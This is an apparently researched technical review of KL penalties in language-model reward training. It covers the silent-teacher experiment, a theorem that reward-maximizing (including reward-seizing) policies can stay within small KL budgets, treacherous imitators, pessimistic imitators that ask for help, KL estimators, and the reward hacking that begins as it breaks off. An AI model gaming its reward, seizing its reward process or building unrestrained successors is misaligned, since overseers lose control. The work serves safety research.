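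The trained part was also small, a single layer that adjusts a fixed model's scores, and it may be better at finding simple strategies than subtle ones. Developers usually train far more of the network, which might let the policy find a less obvious way to please the student within the same 20 nats. Cohen and colleagues claim only that their evidence shows their formal results are "plausibly relevant in practice".

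### How rare silent teachers are

An agent limited to 10 nats can force an outcome as rare as 1 in 22,000. The experimenters guess that real teachers repeatedly say nothing to remarks like the student's in an even smaller share of conversations. If they are right, the 10-nat agent is more than 10 nats from the process that produced the training data, although it is within 10 nats of the model trained on those data. A 10-nat limit measured from the model would then allow behaviour that exceeds the same limit measured from real teachers.

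Suppose real teachers behave this way one time in a million. An agent that always did so would have a KL divergence of at least 13.8 nats from real teachers. For that agent to be within 10 nats of Mixtral, Mixtral would have to assign the behaviour at least 45 times its true probability.

The guess is reasonable for classrooms, but Mixtral was trained to predict documents, which are a different population. Text with the labels "Teacher:" and "Student:" could include worksheets with blanks to fill in, templates, and web pages that lost their contents when someone copied them. In such documents the teacher repeatedly says nothing, and a good predictor should allow for that. Some of Mixtral's apparent error could therefore be an accurate estimate about documents that nobody would want a teacher to imitate. The developer has a similar problem either way, because the teacher can fall silent within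 the KL budget. The remedies differ, since better prediction would fix an error but would not remove such documents from the training data.

The threshold is also right only for behaviour that the agent shows in every conversation. If the 10-nat agent showed some behaviour in half of them, that behaviour would have to be rarer than about 1 in 2 billion among real teachers to put the agent more than 10 nats away from them. The argument therefore works best for a loosely defined behaviour, such as leaving several replies empty, which the agent may well have shown nearly every time. For the 20-nat agent, the threshold is 1 in 485 million even for behaviour shown in every conversation, and intuition is not much use for frequencies that low. Searching a large text collection for conversations with the same labels would be a better guide.

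In an online discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one reader compared the result to adversarial images, which fool a classifier although they differ only slightly from ordinary pictures. The searches are similar, because in both cases an optimizer looks within a small permitted distance for whatever a faulty measure scores highly. But an adversarial image usually looks normal to a person, while anyone can see that a transcript of empty lines is strange.

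The same reader wondered whether a penalty could use this by checking that a conversation looks normal in summary as well as token by token. Comparing the summaries with summaries of the base model's own conversations would not help, because summarizing discards information and the KL divergence between two sets of summaries is never larger than the divergence between the full texts. A policy within 20 nats of Mixtral would still be within 20 nats after both had been summarized. The idea could help if the probabilities of the summaries came from another source, such as a model that assigns "the teacher ignores the student throughout" a much lower probability than Mixtral's conversations imply. The reader also said that a penalty measured from the true policy should do this automatically, but nobody has that policy.

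### Copying as an explanation

Cohen and colleagues explain the result by the simplicity of silence. A model that learns by imitation cannot be sure that the person it imitates would never follow some simple pattern, so it leaves the pattern a fair probability, and reinforcement learning can seek it out. (Their theorem makes a version of this argument precise for an idealized predictor.)

A simpler explanation is that Mixtral copies the text in its context. After a few silent exchanges, the transcript is a short string repeated over and over, like the loops that Chen and Wang measured. Those loops formed from ordinary sentences, so the repeated text need not be simple. The agent would only have to write a few empty replies, and Mixtral's copying mechanism would then produce more. The change of spacing fits this explanation equally well, since Mixtral can copy a layout too.

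These explanations can both be true. Copying describes what the network does when it predicts silence, and the argument from simplicity gives a reason why a good predictor would do this, since a conversation with five empty replies in a row will probably have an empty sixth. In that case Mixtral's prediction after the fifth may be entirely correct, and any error lies in the probability it gives to the first few empty replies.

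But the two accounts imply different things about other kinds of bad behaviour. If copying is the full explanation, the danger is mostly limited to text that repeats itself, and a penalty on repetition would deal with much of it. If simplicity is what matters, a policy could also settle into a pattern that never repeats any wording, such as agreeing with whatever the student has just said, and still have a low KL divergence from the base model. We can't tell from the teacher experiment which account is right, because silence is both simple and repetitive.

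One useful test would be to delete the earlier silent exchanges from Mixtral's context, much as Xu, Wu and colleagues did with loops, and remeasure the probability it assigns to an empty reply. If an empty reply became improbable, copying would be sustaining the teacher's silence. A second test would reward the agent for following a simple rule that requires different wording at every turn, and check whether the KL per turn still falls after the agent has followed the rule a few times.

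## Why a careful predictor leaves simple bad behaviour cheap

Cohen and colleagues explain their silent teacher with an argument from simplicity that applies well beyond that experiment. The argument concerns an idealized base model that uses Bayesian reasoning to learn to imitate a trusted person, the demonstrator. In a new situation, this imitator gives some probability to acts the demonstrator would never perform, and a policy trained for reward can make one of those acts common.

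This becomes dangerous under two further premises. The first is that policies that earn nearly the highest possible reward have short descriptions, since the imitator is especially unlikely to rule out behaviour with a short description. The second is that nearly maximal reward may be a sign that something has gone wrong, for instance that an agent has seized control of the process that sets its reward. If both hold, some of the worst policies have only a small KL divergence from the imitator.

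### Mixtures and short programs

A Bayesian mixture is a predictor that combines many models. Each model ν starts with a weight w(ν), and the weights add up to 1. When new data arrive, the mixture multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave the data, then rescales the weights. The mixture's prediction, written ξ, is the weighted average of the models' predictions. Accurate models gain weight, but the proof relies on the fact that two models that have always made the same predictions keep their original weight ratio, however much data arrives.

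Ray Solomonoff's version, from the 1960s, includes every model that a computer program can express and gives a program of n bits a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The Kolmogorov complexity K of something is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. For an event E, such as an agent being about to email the White House, K(E) is the length of the shortest program that determines from a history whether E is happening.

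### A twin for every model

Theorem 1 in the paper applies at the moment when some event E happens for the first time. Choose any level of expected utility v below the best attainable, as judged by the mixture's own predictions of the world. Some policy does better than v from that moment on, and its KL divergence from the mixture over the whole remaining episode is at most about Δ bits, where

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ(history)) + d.

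Here U is the utility function and ξ(history) is the probability the mixture assigned to what has happened so far. The constant d covers the code that joins the parts, which Cohen and colleagues describe as a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if statements.

To prove this, for any program s in the mixture, we can write a twin that runs s until E happens, then searches for a policy worth more than v and follows it. The third term in Δ covers the information the search needs to test whether a policy is worth more than v. The twin is at most Δ bits longer than s, so it starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of s. The two programs make identical predictions until E happens, so that ratio stays the same however many demonstrations there are. Since the weights of all the programs add up to 1, the weights of all the twins add up to at least 2^−Δ when E happens.

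From then on every twin follows the same near-optimal policy, π\*. For any sequence of later actions, therefore,

ξ(actions) ≥ 2^−Δ × π\*(actions).

The log ratio is at most Δ bits for every sequence, so its average is too. This is the ln(1/p) rule again, with the twins' combined weight as p. As the policy takes more actions like those of π\*, the twins gain weight, and the mixture comes to predict the policy it is meant to constrain. The length of the episode matters only because the twin must encode it. Specifying a length of around a million steps takes about 20 bits, or fewer if the number is round.

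The paper's conversion from bits to nats needs a correction. The proof gives a KL of at most Δ bits, which is Δ × ln 2, or 0.69Δ nats, but the printed theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying. This makes no difference in base 2, where log 2 is 1. With natural logarithms, which the paper uses for its experiment, the printed bound is 1.44Δ nats, which is valid but about twice as large as necessary. The proof shows that a budget of 20 nats is enough for any switch with a Δ of up to 28.9 bits, while the printed formula gives a limit of 13.9 bits.

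### New situations keep coming

More demonstrations bring the imitator closer to the demonstrator, but they may do little to make a larger KL budget safe. In the theorem, more data help mainly because more of the simple events have already occurred, so the simplest event still to come has a larger K(E). Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

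The proof uses the event "the clock reaches step T". Some enormous numbers, such as 10¹⁰⁰, are very short to describe, so there is always a future T that is simple to describe. A policy can copy the imitator until step T, adding no KL, and then change its behaviour.

The wait for a simple new event could be very long. After a trillion steps, the next power of ten is nine trillion steps away. The result matters in practice only if simple new events also happen in the ordinary course of things. Cohen and colleagues think they do, and cite self-driving cars, whose developers keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

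### Close to the imitator, far from the demonstrator

A simpler problem, unrelated to program length, is that KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. Ordinary distances do, so if two towns are each within a mile of a third, they are within two miles of each other.

Suppose the demonstrator never performs some act and the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The demonstrator's KL divergence from the imitator is ln(1/0.99), or 0.01 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the usual standard of training. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the demonstrator, because it sometimes performs the act. A policy that performs the act every time has a divergence of only 4.6 nats from the imitator.

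Training a predictor keeps the demonstrator's divergence from the imitator small, and a KL penalty does the same for the policy's divergence from the imitator. Safety depends on the policy's divergence from the demonstrator, which neither of them controls.

Some other measures can work less well than KL divergence. One is the total variation distance between two policies, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under a limit on this distance, the highest-scoring policy raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the reward. If it raised the probability of any other action, it could move that increase to an optimal one and score higher without being further from the base model. With a limit of 0.1, a policy can move a tenth of its probability from poor outcomes to the single best-scoring one, even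 if that outcome is impossible under the base model. This is true even if the base model is a perfect copy of the demonstrator, in which case a finite limit on KL divergence would rule the outcome out.

A very tight limit on total variation, such as 0.001, guarantees that no outcome becomes more than a tenth of a percentage point more common, which a KL limit of 10 nats does not. But the policy would use that tenth of a point to add probability to the outcomes with the highest reward, where a faulty reward is least trustworthy.

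### Doubts about the premises

Real base models are neural networks, which do not keep a weighted list of all programs. Cohen and colleagues call this the main limitation of their negative result, but they reply that Solomonoff's method formalizes very careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a reason to be wary as predictors become more careful. They also cite Ilya Sutskever's argument that networks generalize well because they approximate a preference for short programs. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, add three recent studies to the same effect, though they state the claim only conditionally. However, the proof also requires the predictor to reserve probability for a twin that starts planning after a new event, and a network could favour simple functions without doing that.

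The size of Δ is a more serious problem than Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. Twenty nats cover only 28.9 bits, less than four characters of ordinary text. No familiar programming language could express a search tree and Bayes' rule in so few bits, and even a tiny program of 300 bits would take 208 nats. The term for the history can also be large. If the mixture gave everything observed so far a probability of about 2 to the power of minus one trillion, stating that exponent could take 40 bits, or 28 nats. Cohen and colleagues note that one can choose v to make the product a simple number, perhaps at some loss of utility. A search set to run for some huge round number of steps might avoid most of this added length, so the problem may lie in the proof rather than the idea.

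However, the theorem gives only an upper limit. A predictor trained on human behaviour must already model people who plan, and a twin that reused that part of the predictor could be much shorter. The KL budget may also be larger than it looks, because the theorem counts KL over an agent's whole lifetime. An average of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 1,000 nats over a million tokens, enough for a description of about 1,443 bits.

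Even if a policy with low KL divergence from the base model exists, training has to find it. A learner that relied on chance would hardly ever sample a switch that takes 20 nats. In the teacher experiment, each additional empty exchange probably raised the total reward a little, so training could learn the behaviour gradually. An agent that can plan might not need such gradual gains. Cohen and colleagues assume an agent clever enough to recognize the unsafe strategies, and they judged their own base model and training too weak to test the theory directly.

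The experiment also did not test the premise that near-optimal policies have short descriptions, because silence is simple whether or not a reward favours it. Cohen and colleagues say this, and claim support only for the other steps.

The premise may not carry over to language models, for two reasons. First, program length doesn't account for running time. "Try every plan and follow the best" is a short program, but no computer could finish running it over a long conversation. A mixture restricted to fast programs would not contain that program, though it might contain one that follows a quick and fairly good rule of thumb.

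In discussing the theorem, Cohen and colleagues also let the agent observe its rewards, so the utility function only has to add up numbers. A language model in ordinary reward training does not see its rewards in the text. The twin's description would then have to include the reward model, which could take billions of bits, unless a short rule like "keep the student cheerful" came close enough. So for today's training methods, the theorem is more useful for explaining how a KL budget can fail than for estimating the budget at which it fails.

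### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a remedy that keeps the KL limit but changes the base model. They use an imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) that deliberately understates the probability of every act. The imitator ranks its models by current weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the total weight of that model and those ranked above it. It then assigns each act the lowest probability that any kept model gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the demonstrator chooses the act instead.

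Here is an invented example with three models of a teacher.

| | Weight | Explains | Sets an exercise | Stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Model C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bayesian mixture | | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Pessimistic imitator, α = 0.2 | | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |

At α = 0.2, the imitator drops model C because its weight of 0.1 is less than 0.2 times the total weight of 1. The imitator then asks for help 10% of the time. A policy that is always silent has a KL divergence of only 2.0 nats from the mixture, but an infinite divergence from the pessimistic imitator. At α = 0.05, model C stays in. For every act, at least one model then assigns a probability of zero, so the imitator always asks for help.

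The guarantee depends on the imitator keeping the true model of the demonstrator in its set of models. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the true model always stays in the set with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. If α is a hundredth of w, that bound is 99%. Whenever the true model is in the set, the imitator never gives an act more probability than the demonstrator does, so any policy within b nats of the imitator is also within b nats of the demonstrator, even though KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality in general. So if the demonstrator would never do something, no policy with a finite KL divergence from the imitator will do it either.

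Requests for help become rarer over time, in the sense that the expected sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. The proven limit on that sum is very loose. In one simulation, an imitator with 531,441 possible models learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and none of the clients left the agency. The theorem's limit on the sum in this case is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all the models started with equal weight.

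A developer would also need the collection to include the true model, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede is often unrealistic, and would need a good estimate of that model's starting weight to set α. Above all, nobody knew how to compute a good approximation for a large language model when Cohen and colleagues proposed using one. They suggest that several separately trained models might stand in for the set of plausible ones, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that those models cover all the relevant possibilities.

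In 2021, people were already disputing how often the imitator would have to ask, in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the forum post that introduced the imitator. They worried about treacherous models, which predict the demonstrator correctly until a chosen moment, like the twins in Theorem 1. One commenter pointed out that if N wrong models can each cause trouble at a different moment, the imitator may have to ask N times. If the accurate model took 100 bits more to describe than a treacherous one, there could be around 2¹⁰⁰ treacherous models ahead of it.

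Cohen guessed the opposite, that a treacherous model would be more complex, because it has to work out the truth and also decide when to depart from it. The commenter replied that a part of a program can be more complex than the whole, since a short program can generate a long one and then run it. They did not settle the question. Another participant thought that most of the danger comes from the ways gradient descent differs from perfect Bayesian reasoning, which no result about ideal imitators addresses.

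Another objection is that a policy held close to its demonstrator cannot do much that the demonstrator couldn't. In the online discussion of the 2025 paper by Cohen and colleagues, one reader argued that people can sensibly reward an outcome such as curing malaria even when they wouldn't have taken the steps towards it themselves. Cohen and colleagues largely accept this limitation, and claim only to offer a way to reach performance that is somewhat better than human and not catastrophic, rather than the best performance possible.

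### Other places to put the pessimism

Later work keeps the idea of asking for help but drops some of the machinery. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) proves that, in general, a learner must either keep consulting its mentor at a constant rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But the rate can fall towards zero if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this to agents that must also earn reward. These agents mostly follow a standard algorithm and ask for help in unfamiliar situations.

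*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes the reward model, rather than the base model, cautious. With this reward, dropping the KL penalty raised the policy's win rate from 36.0% to 40.8% and its KL divergence from 11.6 to 114. With the original reward, dropping the penalty made the policy much worse. This method can be run today, but it lacks a guarantee like the imitator's, and a win rate doesn't measure whether rare disasters became more likely.

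Ebtekar and Cohen use the reasoning behind Theorem 1 to the agent's advantage. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but considers rewards as low as −L possible, for some large L. A Solomonoff mixture must give some weight to a twin that starts optimizing after any simple new event, and likewise to a world in which every reward after that event is −L. If that world has probability p, the agent's expected reward is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. Once this falls to −1, a trusted mentor takes over. With L at 9,999, a probability of 1 in 5,000 is enough to trigger this.

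They prove that, for a large enough L, the agent never brings about a given simple event before a mentor has done it. The agent also learns to do at least about as well as its best mentor, and consults the mentors less and less often. But the required L doubles with every extra bit in the event's description, and nobody can compute the agent exactly. The agent also avoids good novelties as well as bad ones, so it might be unable to achieve something beyond all of its mentors. And it might build a successor without these restraints, which a mentor who took over afterwards might be unable to stop.

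## Response length and how the penalty is computed

A KL penalty or budget applies to a whole response, so its effect depends on the response's length. It also depends on what the training code computes, which is often not the chain rule's sum over tokens.

### Two opposite effects of length

A KL penalty summed over tokens favours short responses when the policy diverges a little from the base model at every token. At 0.04 nats per token, the total is 10 nats over 250 tokens and 40 nats over 1,000. With β = 0.1, the penalty rises from 1 to 4, so the longer response needs 3 more units of reward to match the shorter one's score after the penalty.

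Length has the opposite effect on a switching cost. Suppose it takes 10 nats to move a conversation onto a new course and nothing to keep it there, and the new course earns 0.2 more reward per turn. With β = 0.1, the log-odds formula gives

log-odds of switching = −10 + 2 × (number of turns).

The optimal policy switches in 12% of four-turn conversations, 50% of five-turn ones and 88% of six-turn ones. By ten turns it almost always switches. To keep the switching rate at 50%, β would have to rise in proportion to length, to 0.2 for ten turns and 1 for fifty. A value of β that works on short conversations may therefore fail on long ones.

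If staying on the new course also adds KL, it takes more turns for the switch to become the likelier choice. At 0.5 nats per turn, this happens from the seventh turn. At 2 nats per turn, the extra penalty cancels the extra reward, so the switch isn't worthwhile at any length. Silence and established loops can largely avoid this penalty because they can add almost no KL per turn.

### Longer conversations on the same budget

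To test the effect of length, Cohen and colleagues trained their silent teachers for another 3 million steps on conversations of 512 tokens, twice the original length. They kept the total KL budget at 10 or 20 nats. The share of the teacher's replies that were empty stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20.

If the agent uses its KL budget to reach silence early, a longer conversation has a higher proportion of empty replies, because the extra turns all come after the switch to silence. For example, if only the first 4 replies contain words, 83% of the replies are empty in a conversation with 24 replies and 92% in one with 48. Doubling the length also halves the KL available per token, so one could plausibly have predicted that a longer conversation would contain more odd replies but not a higher proportion of them.

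The 10-nat agent could not stay silent reliably. Once it gave an ordinary reply, it had little of its KL budget left to return to silence, and a longer conversation gives more chances for such a reply. This may have cancelled the benefit of the extra turns.

The agents had also received 50% more training by the time they reached the longer conversations, so some of the increase at 20 nats could come from the extra training. A run that continued at 256 tokens would separate the effect of training from that of conversation length.

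The experiment also shows why average KL per token is misleading. Budgets of 10 nats over 256 tokens and 20 nats over 512 both average 0.039 nats per token, but the second produced more silence. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider the total KL instead. Ten nats can force equally rare outcomes in a response of 100 tokens or 10,000, although the average falls from 0.1 nats per token to 0.001.

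### The cost of padding

A policy can lengthen a response without changing how it writes. Suppose the base model has a 0.3 probability of ending its response after each of ten paragraphs. A policy that always continues adds ln(1/0.7), or about 0.36 nats, of KL divergence each time, for a total of about 3.6 nats. The paragraphs themselves can follow the base model exactly and add nothing.

With β = 0.1, the KL penalty for the ten extra paragraphs lowers the reward by 0.36. If each paragraph raises the reward model's score by more than 0.036, the padding produces a net increase in the penalised reward. Averaged over a response of 1,000 tokens, the paragraphs' 3.6 nats of KL divergence come to only 0.0036 nats per token.

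Padding adds little KL divergence here because the base model does not give a high probability to stopping at any particular point. If it stopped with probability 0.99 at each paragraph end, continuing would add 4.6 nats each time, or 46 nats over ten paragraph ends. A KL penalty therefore discourages padding much more when the reference model is a fine-tuned one that ends its answers promptly than when it is a pretrained one that rambles, such as the Llama model whose text moved from George W. Bush to plant breeders' rights.

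### Length in trained models

Reward training often makes responses longer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes wordiness as a recurring result of both reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. Both methods normally include a KL term for the whole response, but it has not reliably prevented longer responses. This is what one would expect if padding adds little to the KL divergence.

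Lamparth and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a KL weight of 0.02 and an explicit length penalty, which subtracted 4 or 8 from the reward for every 100 tokens. The KL penalty would equal the weaker of these length penalties if the policy diverged by 2 nats at every token. The length penalty shortened responses, but the model also began to express more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended questions. Neither of these side effects occurred without the length penalty.

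Evidence on how the KL penalty affects length is much weaker. MiroMind-M1's developers dropped the penalty to encourage longer reasoning, but that doesn't show how keeping it would have affected length. *Sparse but Critical* reports figures that imply solutions of very roughly 3,600 tokens with DAPO and 1,000 with SimpleRL, but the two models differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of DAPO's missing KL penalty. A proper test would train the same model with several values of β, including zero, and compare response lengths.

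### A sum or a mean over tokens

Some training methods divide the KL by the number of tokens in the response. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) does this when training small models to answer questions in one language from English documents. It subtracts β times the mean KL per token from the reward, with the KL measured against a larger teacher model, not a base model. The stated purpose is to make the penalty's strength independent of length.

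If the penalty is the mean KL per token, a one-off switch adds less to it as the response grows. A switch of 10 nats adds 0.1 nats to the mean in a response of 100 tokens and 0.01 in one of 1,000. The longer response may also gain more reward from the switch.

Padding can reduce a penalty computed as the mean divergence per token. Suppose a 200-token answer has a divergence of 5 nats, or 0.025 per token. Adding 800 tokens of filler with a total divergence of 3.6 nats raises the sum to 8.6 but lowers the mean to 0.0086, about a third of what it was.

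Whether a policy learns to lower its mean penalty by writing longer responses depends on how the penalty is implemented. In *Distill Where the Student Goes*, training adjusts token probabilities on responses the model has already written, so it does not reward the model for lowering the mean this way. Dividing by response length still weakens the pull towards the teacher at each token of a long response. The reward also includes a separate penalty for runaway length.

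In its original form, GRPO divides the whole loss for a response by the response's length. This scales the reward term and the KL term equally, so the balance between them at any one token stays the same, but each token of a long response counts less in an update. For example, training discourages each token of a wrong 2,000-token answer half as strongly as each token of a wrong 1,000-token answer. Dividing by a constant instead, as Kevin's developers did, removes this difference.

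In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a model to predict the reward model's training text, and they give the lowest possible value to any token that this predictor rules out. This rule needs neither a sum nor a mean, and one such token counts in full however long the response is. The reward seems to become unreliable where these tokens appear. A small reward model agreed with a stronger one about which of two responses was better 76% of the time if the policy's response contained no ruled-out tokens, and 58% of the time if it did. But the rule would not penalize padding, because ordinary filler contains only familiar tokens.

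### Estimating KL from one token

Computing the exact per-token KL requires both models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Vocabularies now typically have 130,000 to 260,000 tokens, so storing these probabilities takes a lot of memory. Most code instead estimates the KL at each position from only the token the policy sampled.

The simplest estimate is the log-ratio for that token, which averages to the KL but is sometimes negative. A popular alternative comes from a blog post by John Schulman. Let u be the base model's probability for the token divided by the policy's (papers usually call this r). The estimate is

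u − 1 − ln u,

which has the same average, is never negative and usually varies less between samples when the two models are close.

Suppose the base model chooses between tokens A and B equally often, while the policy writes A 90% of the time.

| Token written | Policy | Base model | Log-ratio | u − 1 − ln u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | −1.61 | 2.39 |
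| Average over the policy's samples | | | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Both estimates have the correct average, but most of the second estimate's average comes from the token that the policy seldom writes. If the policy almost never writes that token, the second estimate will nearly always be too low. In the padding example, suppose the policy stops at only one paragraph end in 10,000. When it continues, the log-ratio is 0.36 nats and the second estimate is 0.06. When it stops, the second estimate is about 2,990. A training log based on the second estimate would therefore show about 0.6 nats for nearly every padded response, when the true figure is 3.6.

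Using more of the distribution avoids this. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) compute the KL exactly for the most probable tokens (32 in their main experiments) and estimate the rest from one extra sample. Leaving out that sample barely changed their results.

### In the reward or in the loss

Code can subtract the KL estimate from the reward, so that training makes responses with a high estimate less likely. It can instead add the estimate to the loss, the quantity that training reduces by adjusting the network's weights. The two methods are not equivalent, because the KL depends on the policy through both the probabilities in the formula and the text that the policy writes, and adding the estimate to the loss normally accounts only for the probabilities.

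Tang and Munos show that the gradient of the log-ratio, the direction in which it changes the weights, averages to zero. So a developer who puts the log-ratio in the loss adds random noise but no KL penalty, whatever the value of β.

The second estimate does affect training when it is used in the loss, as in GRPO. At each token, its gradient is that of the reversed divergence, from base model to policy. But because the policy still generates the text, the overall gradient is not that of a divergence between whole responses in either direction.

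*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested all four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with values of β from 0.05 to 1.

| Estimate | Where the code puts it | Average effect on the weights | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | reward | reduces the KL of the whole response | stable |
| Log-ratio | loss | none | unstable in several runs |
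| u − 1 − ln u | reward | biased | partial or complete collapse |
| u − 1 − ln u | loss | reduces the reversed KL at each token | stable |

They attribute the collapse in the third row to high bias and variance. The example with tokens A and B suggests a more specific cause, which is that the second estimate pushes the policy further from the base model. In that example, the policy writes B too rarely, so a penalty should make it write B more often. The log-ratio does this because its negative value for B acts as a bonus. The second estimate instead penalises B by 2.39 and A by only 0.14, so the policy learns to write B even less often.

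The combination in the last row trains well, but it is a much weaker barrier to rare behaviour. Tang and Munos give the optimal policy under a reversed penalty as

π(y) = β ρ(y) / (λ − reward of y),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose one opening token has a base probability of 1 in 22,000 and leads to 0.3 more reward than any other, and β is 0.1. Under the ordinary KL penalty, the optimal policy chooses it 0.09% of the time. Under the reversed one it chooses it 67% of the time, and that share would hardly change if the token were a thousand times rarer. When an outcome is very rare under the base model and its extra reward exceeds β, its share is approximately 1 − β/(extra reward). Training would still have to sample the token before it could learn to use it, and GRPO rescales rewards, so these percentages illustrate the difference and do not predict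 a particular run.

In practice the two penalties can give similar results. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, the policy reached about the same reward at a given KL with either one. They suggest that the two divergences are nearly equal when the policy stays close to the base model. That holds if the policy makes many small changes, but not if it makes a rare outcome more common. Raising an outcome from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 takes 0.37 nats of ordinary KL and 0.10 nats of reversed KL. The penalties gave clearly different results when Tang and Munos trained the 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter one. The log-ratio, used in a way that gives the right gradient at each token, steadily reduced the KL, while the second estimate in the loss reduced it only a little.

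### Divergence that comes later

Even a correct gradient for each per-token KL misses part of the gradient for the whole response. Write ℓₜ for the log-ratio at token t. Training changes the log-probability of each token the policy wrote, in proportion to a weight:

- sequence-level gradient: ℓₜ + ℓₜ₊₁ + … up to the end of the response
- token-level gradient: ℓₜ alone

The sequence-level weight includes the later terms because each token affects what the policy writes next. Suppose an opening word adds 0.5 nats itself but leads into an unusual style that adds 30 more. The sequence-level gradient weights the opening word by 30.5 nats on average, while the token-level gradient weights it by 0.5. The token-level gradient still pulls each later token towards the base model, but it doesn't penalize the opening word for the 30 nats that follow.

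Omitting the divergence at later tokens from the gradient can change whether the penalty favours silence or loops over ordinary answers. Suppose the policy's ordinary answers have 1,000 tokens and diverge by 0.04 nats at each, while falling silent diverges by 10 nats at the first token and nothing afterwards. The sequence-level gradient compares the totals, 40 nats and 10, and favours silence. The token-level gradient compares only the first tokens, 0.04 nats and 10, and favours the ordinary answer. A penalty on the whole response can thus push a policy towards text on which it agrees with the base model, however useless that text is. The sequence-level gradient is correct in this case, because the objective penalises total divergence.

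A summed penalty favours short responses because stopping avoids later divergence. With a token-level penalty in the loss, the gradient gives the end-of-sequence token no credit for avoiding that divergence, so the pressure towards short responses largely disappears.

Researchers disagree about which gradient works better, though Tang and Munos found that sequence-level gradients reduced KL faster when matching the larger model. Shah and colleagues compared the two stable combinations in their table at β = 0.05, and putting the log-ratio in the reward, which gives the sequence-level gradient, worked better. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average relative gain was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training data. For the Llama model, it was 16% and 4%.

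Zhang and Ba recommend the token-level gradient for reasoning models and agents. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine. An existing method with sequence-level KL reached an average accuracy of 10.6%, compared with 31.2% for ordinary GRPO and 34.8% for their token-level version.

Response length may explain part of the disagreement. The sequence-level weight adds up the random variation in every later log-ratio, so it gets noisier as responses get longer. Shah and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens in the comparison above, while Zhang and Ba base their advice on long reasoning. Zhang and Ba's 10.6% also comes from a complete method by other researchers, so parts of that method other than the gradient could have contributed to the poor result.

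Zhang and Ba also measure KL from a moving average of the policy's own recent weights, instead of from a fixed model. This average gradually absorbs changes in the policy, so after the policy switches to a new behaviour, the KL penalty on that behaviour shrinks over time. A low KL in such a run therefore doesn't mean that the policy is still close to its starting point.

### How common KL penalties are now

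Accounts differ on how common KL penalties are. Shah and colleagues called them ubiquitous in 2025, and Zhang and Ba describe them as still common in large training runs, citing a 2025 Kimi project among others. Lambert, however, lists many RLVR recipes that drop the penalty, including those for recent Kimi models, though these may not be the Kimi models that Zhang and Ba mean. Penalties still seem to be usual when the reward comes from a model of human preferences, but optional when a program can check the answer.

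Developers who keep the penalty often give it a very small weight. The table shows how much the penalty would subtract from the reward at some weights if the code used the full sum over tokens. The last column uses the earlier example of 100 unrelated tokens with a divergence of 921 nats.

| Training run | β | Penalty for a 10-nat switch | Penalty for the nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and Munos, mathematics | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
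| Shah and colleagues, number puzzles | 0.005 | 0.05 | 4.6 |
| Lamparth and colleagues, general requests | 0.02 | 0.2 | 18 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, news summaries (2019) | 0.1 | 1 | 92 |

If the reward for a correct answer is 1, a penalty weight of 0.001 does almost nothing to discourage a 10-nat switch, but it nearly cancels the reward for a response full of nonsense. This may be why small weights help keep training stable. Zhang and Ba needed a small positive β to prevent collapse when they trained all of a model's parameters. On the number puzzles, Shah and colleagues trained on responses from copies of the policy that were 5 to 20 updates old. Training was unstable without a penalty and stable with either of the two combinations that had worked before.

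## Reward hacking observed under a KL penalty

A policy can exploit its reward even when the code computes the KL penalty correctly. A large enough reward outweighs the penalty on a large divergence, so only measuring the divergence can show whether the policy stayed close to its base model. The silent teacher had a hard limit of 10 or 20 nats, so we know it stayed close to its base model. One of the better-documented cases with an ordinary penalty comes from mathematics.

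### A model that answers "1" to nearly every problem

RLVR normally checks each response against a known correct answer. When none is available, developers can use majority voting. The model answers the same problem several times, and each response earns a point if its final answer matches the most common one.

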